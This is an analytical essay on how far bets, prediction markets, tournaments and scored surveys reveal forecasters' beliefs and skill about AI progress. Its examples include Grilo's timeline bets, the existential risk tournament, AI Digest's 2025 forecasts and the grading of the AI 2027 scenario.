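In January 2025, in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, Grilo (2025) offered a second bet, this time to anyone with much shorter timelines than most AI experts. He would pay $10,000 if a Metaculus question on superintelligent AI resolved by the end of 2028, and receive $10,000 if it didn't. Both sums would rise with inflation, and he was open to a later date. He had also approached some prominent people who worry about AI, without success. The next day he wrote that people were probably not taking his bet because "they do not actually believe in short AI timelines".

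Readers suggested other explanations. Yanni Kyriacos asked why anyone who wanted AI to go well would put $10,000 into a bet instead of donating it. The user OscarD thought donations might do more good now than in 2029. Grilo answered that large donors should already have moved money between years until it did equal good in each. But those donors would base this on their own timelines, so someone with shorter timelines will think they are saving too much for later and will still prefer to donate now.

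Another reader, Pivocajs, objected that many people with short timelines also expect superintelligent AI to kill them, so they would probably not live to use the $10,000 if they won. Such people need a higher probability of winning to break even. At even odds, that probability is 1/(1 + v), where v is the share of its normal value that the prize would have for the winner, allowing for the chance that Grilo could not pay. It is 56% if v is 80%, and 91% if v is 10%, which is roughly what a 90% chance of doom implies. Grilo acknowledged that no deadline would make the bet profitable for someone pessimistic enough about being paid.

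Pivocajs also made a counteroffer, which was more informative than the refusals. If Grilo paid $10,000 at the start, Pivocajs would not promise to repay $20,000 at the beginning of 2029, but would consider repaying $15,000. Over four years, repaying $20,000 implies interest of about 19% a year, and repaying $15,000 implies about 11%. Someone who could borrow at around 11% would give the same answer whatever their AI timelines.

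A year later, the user fergusq pointed out a problem with the question. The question is how long superintelligence will take to arrive after "weak" general AI, an earlier and vaguely defined milestone, so a dispute about the milestone could prevent a clear resolution even after superintelligence had arrived. Grilo replied that no money would change hands in that case. This is fair, but it makes the bet less attractive to both sides.

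How strongly a refusal suggests that someone is insincere about having short timelines depends on how many sincere people would have accepted. If 2% of them would accept and nobody else would, a refusal is 98% as likely from a sincere person as from anyone else, which is about 0.03 bits of evidence against sincerity. If half would accept, a refusal is a full bit of evidence. The 2% figure seems closer to the truth, given the objections and that the offer had been public for less than a day when Grilo drew his conclusion. The private refusals may be stronger evidence because those people had certainly seen an offer, but they had most of the same reasons to decline.

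Grilo has had more success with a nearer event. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 kUSD* describes a May 2025 bet on whether US unemployment in 2027 will stay below 8%. Grilo risks $2,000 to gain $1,000 if it does, so he needs to put the probability above two-thirds to expect a profit. Money will probably still be useful to Manheim if unemployment is high, and may even be more useful than usual. He could therefore accept the bet as insurance even if he thinks the probability of high unemployment is somewhat below his break-even point of one-third.

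Caplan's claim is about people who refuse to bet at all, and that is better evidence of what they believe than turning down one stranger's terms. But an economist replying on Econlib compares this pressure to bet with boys daring a classmate to pull a girl's ponytail and calling him afraid when he refuses, though he may just be polite. People may also refuse to bet because they dislike gambling, have little money to spare or don't want to negotiate terms. A refusal is stronger evidence if the person could choose the event, the odds and the time of payment, and still found nothing to bet on.

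### Prices on distant AI questions

In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens, or shares that pay $1 if it doesn't. Readers often treat a share's price as the probability that it will pay out. For AI questions that resolve far in the future, these prices can be misleading for the same reasons as the odds of individual bets.

Locking up traders' money for years can keep them from correcting a wrong price. Suppose a market resolves in ten years and pays no interest, and traders could earn 5% a year elsewhere. A dollar in ten years is worth 61 cents today. A trader who gives the event probability p₁ will pay up to 0.61 × p₁ for a "yes" share, and one who gives it p₂ will pay up to 0.61 × (1 − p₂) for a "no" share. Their payments must total a dollar to back the pair of shares, so they will trade only if p₁ exceeds p₂ by at least 63 percentage points. The gap is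 28 points for a market that resolves in five years and 5 points for one that resolves in a year. If the price is wrong by less than this, traders who intend to hold their shares until the end have no reason to correct it. They can sell earlier, but the buyer faces the same problem for the remaining years.

Prices also fall when traders expect money to be worth less to them after advanced AI. If a dollar would be worth half as much to a trader once AGI exists, someone who gives AGI a 50% chance will pay at most 33 cents for a "yes" share, even ignoring lock-up. Hedging can push prices up. A commenter on *Link bets do not necessarily reveal beliefs* notes that the market as a whole hedges, so an asset that does well when others do badly costs more than its expected return would justify. A share that pays after an AI crash should therefore trade above the probability of a crash.

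Exchanges can reduce the cost of lock-up by paying interest on the money behind open positions. If the rate matches what traders could earn elsewhere, this cost disappears. Manifold has instead given traders interest-free loans of its play money against their bets. A trader who expects the world to end can then bet on distant questions without tying up funds, and won't have to repay the loan if the world does end. But play money gives traders less reason to correct a wrong price. Barnett and Besiroglu offered their opponents a series of two-year contracts in place of one long bet. All of these measures help with lock-up, but they don't address the problem that money may be less useful after AGI.

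Questions that resolve soon avoid most of these problems but cover narrower events. An undated article in The Information reports that traders on Manifold thought AGI was as likely to arrive before 2036 as after. On Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, the odds that OpenAI would announce AGI during the following year were 11% to 15%. Tying up money for one year matters little, and the winners could probably still enjoy it. But OpenAI decides whether to make an announcement, and its employees may know in advance. According to the article, companies were scrambling to stop their staff from betting on confidential information. The price may therefore reflect what insiders know about OpenAI's plans more than what anyone believes about when AGI will arrive.

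## How much one resolved prediction says about a forecaster

One resolved prediction is weak evidence of how well someone forecasts, even when the forecaster published an honest probability and nobody disputes how the question resolved. An event given a 10% chance can happen even if 10% was the right forecast. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of twenty independent events, there is an 88% chance that at least one will happen. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) criticises the habit, even among statisticians, of judging an analysis by its result.

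A handful of outcomes is not much better evidence than one. If a forecaster correctly gives each of ten independent events a 10% chance, three or more of them will still happen about 7% of the time. An onlooker might then wrongly conclude that the forecaster is badly calibrated.

One outcome is evidence about a forecaster only in comparison with other forecasts. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the result favors a rival who said 50% over the forecaster by a factor of five, but it favors the forecaster over a rival who said 5% by a factor of two. If nobody else gave a probability, whoever scores the forecast has to supply one for comparison, such as the rate at which similar events have happened before.

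### How quickly weight builds up

In the olympiad bet, Yudkowsky gained one bit on Christiano because he had given the event 16% and Christiano had given it 8%. Most questions of this kind would produce much less, because the event usually doesn't happen, and the forecaster at 8% then gains only 0.131 bits. If 16% is the right probability, the forecaster who gave it expects to gain

0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.131 = 0.050 bits

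on each question. If 8% is right, the other forecaster expects to gain

0.92 × 0.131 − 0.08 × 1 = 0.041 bits

Suppose one forecaster gives 16% on every question and another gives 8%. An onlooker who at first considers them equally likely to be better, and who wants odds of 20 to 1 before deciding, needs 4.3 bits of evidence. That takes about 87 independent questions if 16% is right and 106 if 8% is right.

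These are averages, and chance can easily delay a clear result. After 100 questions, the better forecaster has only about an even chance of having reached a lead of 20 to 1, and about a one-in-ten chance of being behind. A lead that large does offer some protection against picking the wrong forecaster, because if one forecaster's probabilities are exactly right, the other has at most a 5% chance of ever getting that far ahead.

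The number of questions depends heavily on how far apart the forecasts are.

| The two forecasts | Expected gain per question for whoever is right | Questions needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 0.0045 to 0.0056 bits | 765 to 960 |
| 45% and 55% | 0.029 bits | 149 |
| 8% and 16% | 0.041 to 0.050 bits | 87 to 106 |
| 25% and 75% | 0.79 bits | 5 or 6 |
| 10% and 90% | 2.5 bits | 2 |

When two forecasts are near 50%, halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of questions needed to tell them apart. For rare events, the number rises as the probabilities fall, even if the ratio between the forecasts stays the same. Distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about nine times as many questions as distinguishing 8% from 16%, because the informative outcome happens less often.

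When one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 90%, a single result can nearly settle which of them is the better forecaster. It moves the odds from even to 9 to 1 in favor of the one who gave the outcome the higher probability, and a second such result in the same direction makes them 81 to 1. But disagreements this large are hard to find. Yudkowsky had trouble naming anything he was 75% sure of that Christiano put at 25%, and even with that gap they would have needed five or six questions.

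All these figures assume that one of the two forecasters is exactly right. If the events happen 12% of the time, the forecaster at 16% gains less than 0.005 bits a question over the other on average, and whoever leads after 100 questions will mostly have been lucky. Both forecasters are four points off in that case, so the small gap is not a fault in the scoring.

### How large a lead has to be

Many contests rank people by their average Brier scores, and MacKay calculates how large a lead must be to rule out luck with reasonable confidence. If two people's forecasts typically differ by δ, the difference between their average scores over N independent questions has a standard deviation of at most δ/√N due to chance. For 100 questions and forecasts 0.1 apart, this limit is 0.01. A lead therefore needs to exceed 0.02, or two standard deviations, for 95% confidence. Typical scores are around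 0.25.

MacKay's own victory in his department's 2010 World Cup contest fails this test. He won by 0.002 over 64 matches and concludes that he was probably lucky. He thinks the contest could determine the leading players' ranks only to within three to five places.

Even a forecaster who always gives the correct probability will seldom lead a close rival by 0.02 in average Brier score after 100 questions. Suppose every event is a toss-up, and one person always says 50% while a rival says 40% or 60%. The first person's expected lead is only 0.1², or 0.01. After 100 questions, they have about a 16% chance of being behind and the same chance of leading by more than 0.02. After 400 questions, the chance of being behind falls to about 2%.

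Someone who wants advice on many minor decisions can reasonably ignore a difference between two forecasters that is too small to show up over 100 questions. The difference can matter more to a government that will act if a risk exceeds 10% and has two advisers, one who estimates the risk at 5% and one at 15%. Their average scores may be nearly identical, but the decision depends on which of them is right.

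Showing that a forecaster is better than its rival takes many more predictions when the rival is already good. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a contest in which AI agents try to forecast better than the prices on Polymarket. An agent's edge is the amount by which its average Brier score beats the market's. The paper assumes that the agent and the market differ by 15 points, that the events are toss-ups, and that an onlooker wants an 80% chance of detecting a real edge at the 5% significance level. Under these assumptions, the number of predictions needed is 0.139 divided by the square of the edge.

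| Edge over the market | Predictions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 350 |
| 0.01 | 1,400 |
| 0.008 | 2,200 |
| 0.003 | 15,500 |

An agent that differed from the market by 15 points and was exactly right every time would have an edge of 0.15², or 0.0225. The figure of 350 therefore applies to an outstanding forecaster. In a simulation based on published results, the best AI agents had edges of only about 0.003 to 0.005. The contest could run about 200 rounds a year with seven questions each. At that rate, an edge of 0.008 would take more than a year and a half to detect, and an edge of 0.003 about eleven years. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had no results from real agents when they made these estimates, and they treated the questions as independent.

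When the predicted events are infrequent, it can take much longer to tell whether a forecaster is skilled. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, compare election forecasters with a pundit who guesses by tossing a coin. A forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time has only a 37.5% chance of being ahead of the pundit after one election, because often both are right or both are wrong. The forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time needs 2,236 years to have the same chance.

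They also imagine a race repeated every four years in which the favourite always has an 89% chance. A forecaster who says 89% each time needs 28 years to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than someone who says 50%. For the same chance against someone who says 85%, they need 2,588 years. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that elections are independent and that forecasters' skill never changes.

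### Questions that share a cause

It might seem that election forecasters could be tested faster on the results in each state. But states tend to surprise forecasters in the same direction in the same year, for example because polls everywhere miss the same voters. Grimmer and colleagues show the effect with a formula for the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy:

variance = σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

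Here N is the number of states, T is the number of elections, σ² is the variance of a single result, and ρ is the correlation between any two states' results in the same election. Adding states shrinks the first term but not the second, which shrinks only with more elections.

N questions with correlation ρ give only as much information about a forecaster as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. If 100 questions about AI resolve in the same year and have a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about nine independent questions. Adding more questions with the same correlation could never raise that number above ten. Questions about AI benchmarks, revenue and investment all depend partly on the general pace of progress, so their correlation could well be higher than 0.1.

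Ignoring correlation between predictions can make evidence look far stronger than it is. Suppose ten milestones all depend on one technical breakthrough, so that AI reaches either all of them or none. One forecaster gives each milestone 16% and another gives each 8%. If the breakthrough comes, each milestone counts one bit in favour of the first forecaster, and adding them up gives ten bits, or odds of about 1,000 to 1. But the forecasters disagreed about only one uncertain event, so the correct total is one bit, or 2 to 1.

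When many questions depend on the same event, a forecaster can also get a high score by gambling on that event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of forecasting many political and economic events of 2025 before the US presidential election of 2024. An honest forecaster averages over both possible winners, while one who assumes that a particular side will win can score much better or much worse, depending on the result.

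Suppose each event has a 90% chance if one party wins and 10% if the other does, and the election is a toss-up. The honest forecast is 50% on everything, which scores 0.25. A gambler who bets on one party forecasts 90% and scores 0.09 on average if that party wins, but 0.73 if it loses. The gambler's expected score is therefore 0.41, much worse than the honest score. But if there are gamblers on both sides, one of them will almost certainly get the best score.

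Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. The forecasts must also be made on different dates. Otherwise, the same election would affect every period, and a gambler who guessed the result correctly would win in all of them.

### Winners among many forecasters

People mostly hear about forecasters who were right. If 1,000 people guess the answers to ten yes/no questions by tossing coins, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right. That person's record would look remarkable to anyone who didn't know about the other 999.

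Bayes' rule applies here as it does to a screening test for a rare disease. Suppose one forecaster in 1,000 can foresee such events perfectly and everyone else guesses, with a 50% chance of being right each time. Ten correct answers are 1,024 times as likely from the perfect forecaster, but the prior odds were 1 to 999, so the odds that a person with a perfect record has real foresight are only about even. Someone who first hears of a forecaster through a famous success should start from similarly low odds.

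A large contest can also fail to reward its best forecasters. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated contests with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors in their probabilities ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. In one-on-one comparisons, a contestant whose typical error was five points smaller than a rival's beat that rival about 75% of the time, and one whose error was ten points smaller did so about 90% of the time. But the most likely overall winner was around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate ones never won.

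The best contestants all gave nearly the same forecasts, so they got nearly the same score. The less accurate contestants' forecasts were scattered around the true probabilities. Most of these contestants did worse, but a few erred by luck towards the actual outcomes on many questions, and one of them usually came first. When Aldous made even the best contestants inaccurate, with errors of at least 10 or 15 points, better forecasters became more likely to win, though they won less reliably than one might expect.

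In his model, contestants make independent mistakes, but real contestants read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. They therefore cover fewer possible sets of answers, which may reduce the number of lucky winners. Still, winning one large contest is weaker evidence of skill than beating a single rival chosen in advance.

A second contest helps distinguish skill from luck, because luck seldom repeats. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) explains how the Good Judgment Project, a research project on forecasting tournaments, found its superforecasters. The project ran seasons of about nine months with over 100 questions each and picked the top 2% of participants. They stayed accurate in later years, over hundreds of new questions, which luck alone would hardly explain. But they also worked in elite teams by then, so teamwork may account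 for some of their later success.

Nobody can run tournament seasons for long-range AI forecasts, because the questions take years to resolve. Atanasov and Himmelstein review substitutes for such tournaments, including tests of reasoning, how often forecasters update, and how close their forecasts are to the group's average. They rank closeness to the group's average just below past accuracy as a sign of skill. But that measure would count against anyone with unusual AI timelines, and those are often the forecasters people most want to assess.

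### Who chooses the questions

A forecaster can improve an average score by avoiding hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove this for the Brier score, where lower is better. On an event with a true probability of q, even someone who knows q can expect no better than q(1 − q). This is worse than 0.09 for every event with a probability between 10% and 90%, so a forecaster who wants to keep an average of 0.09 should skip all such events.

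The choice of questions affects rankings even when everybody answers all of them. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a contest has 50 toss-ups and 50 rare events, each with a 5% chance, and lower scores are better. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but does no better than chance on the toss-ups, and averages 0.125. Another has no special knowledge of the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the toss-ups, and wins with an average of about 0.10. A forecaster who is unusually good at foreseeing rare AI disasters could therefore rank below one who is fairly good at guessing which company will release a model first.

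One side of a bet often proposes the question. Suppose two people compare 50 forecasts and bet on the one where they differ most. Each person has probably made some careless errors, and the largest gap is likely to be on a question where at least one of them made a serious error. The result correctly scores the two probabilities, but it makes the loser's other forecasts look less reliable than they are. Christiano thought something like this had happened with the olympiad.

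### Prizes and deadlines

Contest organisers can make these problems worse by giving prizes only to the leaders. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question contest in which a perfect forecaster competes against 30 others. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts, 16.2% after distorting one forecast, and 17.3% after distorting two. The gain from distorting a single forecast was much smaller in contests with more than about ten questions.

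Some forecasters deliberately choose answers to maximise their chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer. The winner of a 2022 contest, whom Paleka and colleagues quote, admitted to doing this. The winner also considered how many competitors were likely to give similar forecasts, since a correct answer that everyone else also gives doesn't improve anyone's rank.

Deadlines can distort forecasts too. On one platform, a forecaster expected to earn many points quickly if the US government sued a large technology company. Otherwise, the question would probably stay open for about five years, and the forecaster expected not to care about the points by then. Questions about whether AI will reach a milestone by 2030 work the same way, because only a "yes" can resolve them early.

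A badly designed score can reward forecasters for reporting probabilities far from what they believe. Sempere and Lawsen examined a rule that several platforms used in 2021, which averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open. They imagine an event with a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and no chance after that, on a question that stays open for a year unless the event happens. If it happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it, so a mistaken high forecast worsens the score only slightly. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 74% for those two weeks instead of 10%.

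A proper score avoids that error, but public attention still often goes to whichever AI forecaster made the most extreme prediction that came true.

### The right answer for the wrong reason

A forecaster can be right about an event and wrong about why it happens. Suppose an AI system could pass a test by either of two methods. One forecaster gives the first method a 15% chance of succeeding and the second 1%, for a total of 16%. A rival gives them 3% and 5%, for a total of 8%. If the system then passes by the second method, the first forecaster scores better on whether it would pass, having given that twice the probability the rival did. But the rival gave the second method five times the probability the first forecaster did, so an onlooker who wants to know who understands AI better should favour the rival.

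The answer to the original question can't show this, because either method would have counted as "yes". If the forecasters recorded only their total probabilities, readers have to rely on their published reasons, which seldom include numbers. In the olympiad bet, Christiano had thought a traditional theorem prover was the most likely route to gold, but general language models got there first. Nobody can calculate how many bits of evidence that provides for one forecaster over the other, because neither had divided his probability among the possible routes.

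### When one result is enough

One result can outweigh a hundred ordinary ones if a forecaster gave it almost no chance. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* lists four forecasts from the morning of that election. FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 72% chance of winning, the New York Times 91%, the Huffington Post 98% and the Princeton Election Consortium 99%.

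Donald Trump won the 2016 US presidential election. Assuming that forecasters gave him all the probability they didn't give Clinton, FiveThirtyEight gave him 28% and the Princeton Election Consortium 1%, so the result favoured FiveThirtyEight by 28 to 1, or 4.8 bits. It favoured FiveThirtyEight over the Huffington Post by 14 to 1 and over the New York Times by about 3 to 1. A Clinton win would have favoured the Consortium over FiveThirtyEight by less than half a bit. The 28 to 1 ratio is sensitive to rounding, because a forecast reported as 99% could have been anything from 98.5% to 99.5%, which would put the ratio anywhere from 19 to 1 to 56 to 1.

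Even this result did not show that 28% was right. FiveThirtyEight had also made Clinton the favourite, and anyone who had given Trump a 60% chance would have scored about one bit higher. The result was evidence against near-certainty. Sam Wang, a co-founder of the Consortium, blamed state polls that were wrong in a way not seen in earlier presidential elections. But a forecaster who says 99% is also claiming that the polls are very unlikely to fail so badly. A forecaster who had given Clinton a 98% chance later wrote for the Center for Politics about spending a long time considering what went wrong, and came to oppose promoting such forecasts to the general public.

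The same arithmetic applies to theories of AI progress. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure of a theory under which AI has a 0.1% chance of reaching some milestone within five years, and thinks the chance is 30% if the theory is wrong. If AI reaches the milestone in that time, the likelihood ratio against the theory is 300, and the forecaster's confidence in it should fall from 95% to 6%. That one question provides 8.2 bits of evidence, about as much as 165 to 200 questions on which one forecaster says 8% and another says 16%.

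An onlooker also has to be sure that the event happened. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% for rulings made with an AI search tool. If 2% of rulings are wrong, a "yes" ruling has about a 2.1% chance even when the theory is true, and the likelihood ratio falls from 300 to about 15. People usually check important results much more carefully, but a surprising announcement from an AI company may deserve a ratio of no more than about 15 on the day it is made.

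## Scoring many AI predictions together

A set of forecasts is better evidence about a forecaster than a single forecast, provided the questions do not all depend on the same thing. Since 2025, several groups have scored sets of AI forecasts, using methods that range from a 172-question tournament to a check on how closely events have matched one detailed scenario. A forecaster can do well under one method and badly under another, because the methods reward different things.

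### The existential risk tournament

The largest set comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts between June and October 2022. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

Both groups underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four results that later occurred. The last column shows the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

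| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The experts' figure for the olympiad is close to Christiano's 8%, and the superforecasters' is far below it. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, or six bits. But all four results depend on how fast language models improved, so together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than one typical ratio, roughly 3 to 1.

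The experts' advantage disappeared over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not statistically significant. The advantage disappeared partly because the experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

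Two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, did better than the individual forecasters. FRI explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. On questions like these, people who expect little to change get good scores, even if they would miss a sudden jump in AI. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but did not clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

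The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would put the experts about 3.2 bits ahead on this question, while a "no" would put the superforecasters only 0.12 bits ahead.

### The expert panel

FRI also runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's monthly surveys, which let FRI score short-run forecasts before the long-run ones resolve.

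The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported the panel's forecasts for artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

Those dates can't be scored for a long time, but AI has already progressed faster than some of the shorter-term forecasts predicted. In another 2026 post, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, FRI concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that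 most had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, while AI experts were closer but still expected progress to be too slow. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they predicted something in six months, people should have expected it in six to 18 months.

Todd found that correction after seeing the results, so it still needs a test on new forecasts. His ranking also puts the groups roughly in order of how fast they expected AI to improve. When AI improves quickly, the group that expected the fastest improvement will look best, whether or not it understood the reasons.

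A percentage in a forecast may not be a probability. LEAP panellists predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose each of several scenarios as the best match for reality. In reporting the panel's first results, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) presented these shares as the probabilities of the scenarios. FRI changed the wording after commenters under its *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected. The two numbers can be far apart. Someone who expects a scenario to get 55% of the votes, with a typical error of three points, thinks it has about a 95% chance of winning a majority. If it then wins with 54%, the prediction of the vote share was very good, but a reader who took 55% as a probability would give the forecaster little credit.

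### A year of benchmark forecasts

A survey by the website AI Digest covered a single year, so nearly all its questions resolved quickly. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, answering between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the respondents' answers with the results.

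| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming tasks) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
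| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The intervals for the five benchmarks contained the result 81% of the time on average. This is limited evidence of excellent calibration because it rests on only five related results. More than a hundred people gave intervals for each benchmark, but all the intervals for a given benchmark were scored against the same result.

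The median for FrontierMath was also less impressive than it looks. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score on the benchmark rose from 2% to about 25%. The median was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. These errors offset each other, so the overall median was almost exactly right.

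SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark on which the median was too high, perhaps partly because some of its tests are faulty. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. The problems with faulty tests make up about 16% of the benchmark.

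The respondents did worse on questions about the effects of AI. Their median forecasts gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. All three ratings rose. The medians' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

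The most striking error was on revenue, where the median respondent predicted only about half of what the companies reached, even though half of the respondents expected AI that outperforms humans at every task by 2030. One respondent reported the same pattern on the blog Planned Obsolescence, with answers that were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

The survey scores also did not clearly distinguish people with short timelines from those with long ones. On the benchmark questions, where higher scores are better, those who expected such AI by 2030 averaged −0.014 and the others 0.059. This gap is tiny given that individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, and it was not statistically significant (p = .39). Epoch AI points out that people can agree about benchmarks and disagree about what they mean. For example, Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege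 Erdil, who has argued that AI will take decades to reach human level, both expect high benchmark scores, so seeing such scores would not settle their disagreement.

AI Digest has repeated the survey for 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists questions on benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, and adds one on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up developers' work. The forecasts resolve at the end of 2026.

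### The pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes AI progress in detail up to a takeoff during 2027, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledges that vague claims are more likely to be true, but says details give readers specific hypotheses to test. If ten independent details each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 11%, so checking whether everything in a scenario happened is a poor way to grade it.

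AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures the pace of change relative to the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means that a quantity is moving as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario appeared and $500 billion in October 2025, a level that the scenario had a company reaching in June. The rise took about six months rather than the predicted two, or roughly a third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

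The graders then average the multipliers within categories and combine the categories, which gives 58% to 66% depending on the method. Their headline figure for 2025 was about 65%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and the median prediction is 84%. The graders preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they consider less central than what AI can do. This is reasonable, but it lowers the result by at least nine points.

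One measurement can also have two multipliers, depending on which predicted trajectory it is compared with. The length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace of one trajectory from the authors' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on their originally published graph, which contained an error.

The scenario's takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33 months. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months and end after 51, which means it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so they moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

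A pace ratio shows how to adjust the scenario, but it is not a probability score. It does not depend on how confident anyone was, so it does not penalize overconfidence. Lifland and Kokotajlo co-wrote the scenario, so both get the same 65%. But its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, whereas Lifland's median for a superhuman AI coder was 2030. A proper score would have counted slow progress in 2025 in favor of Lifland's forecast over Kokotajlo's.

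The scenario's qualitative claims are even harder to grade. The forecasters judged that most were on pace, but admitted that one long passage described practices that already existed at publication. The scenario also put rival companies three to nine months behind the leader, when the real gap was about two months at most. The forecasters were unsure how to count an episode in which a chatbot called itself "MechaHitler", because the scenario excluded behaviour that users had deliberately prompted. With few fixed criteria, they had to settle these questions themselves.

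The AI Futures Project's August 2026 grading, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, puts reality at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo used 75%. But the graders had also removed old predictions, including the 2025 benchmark targets. One of those was a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. The rise in the estimate from 65% to 75% therefore cannot be attributed to faster progress alone. The choice of averaging method made at least as large a difference in the first grading.

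The August grading lists public attention to AI as the biggest error, because the survey chosen to measure it showed no progress. It also raises the possibility that another measure would have been better, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier.

In the first grading, AI's uplift to software research had a multiplier of only 17%. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the grading team explained that this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of the starting uplift. Suppose a scenario predicts that AI will speed up research 1.2 times at first and 1.4 times a year later, but a better study then shows that the true figures were 1.05 and 1.23. The uplift grew by 0.18, which is 90% of the predicted 0.20. Measured from the scenario's starting point of 1.2, however, it grew by only 0.03, or 15% of the prediction.

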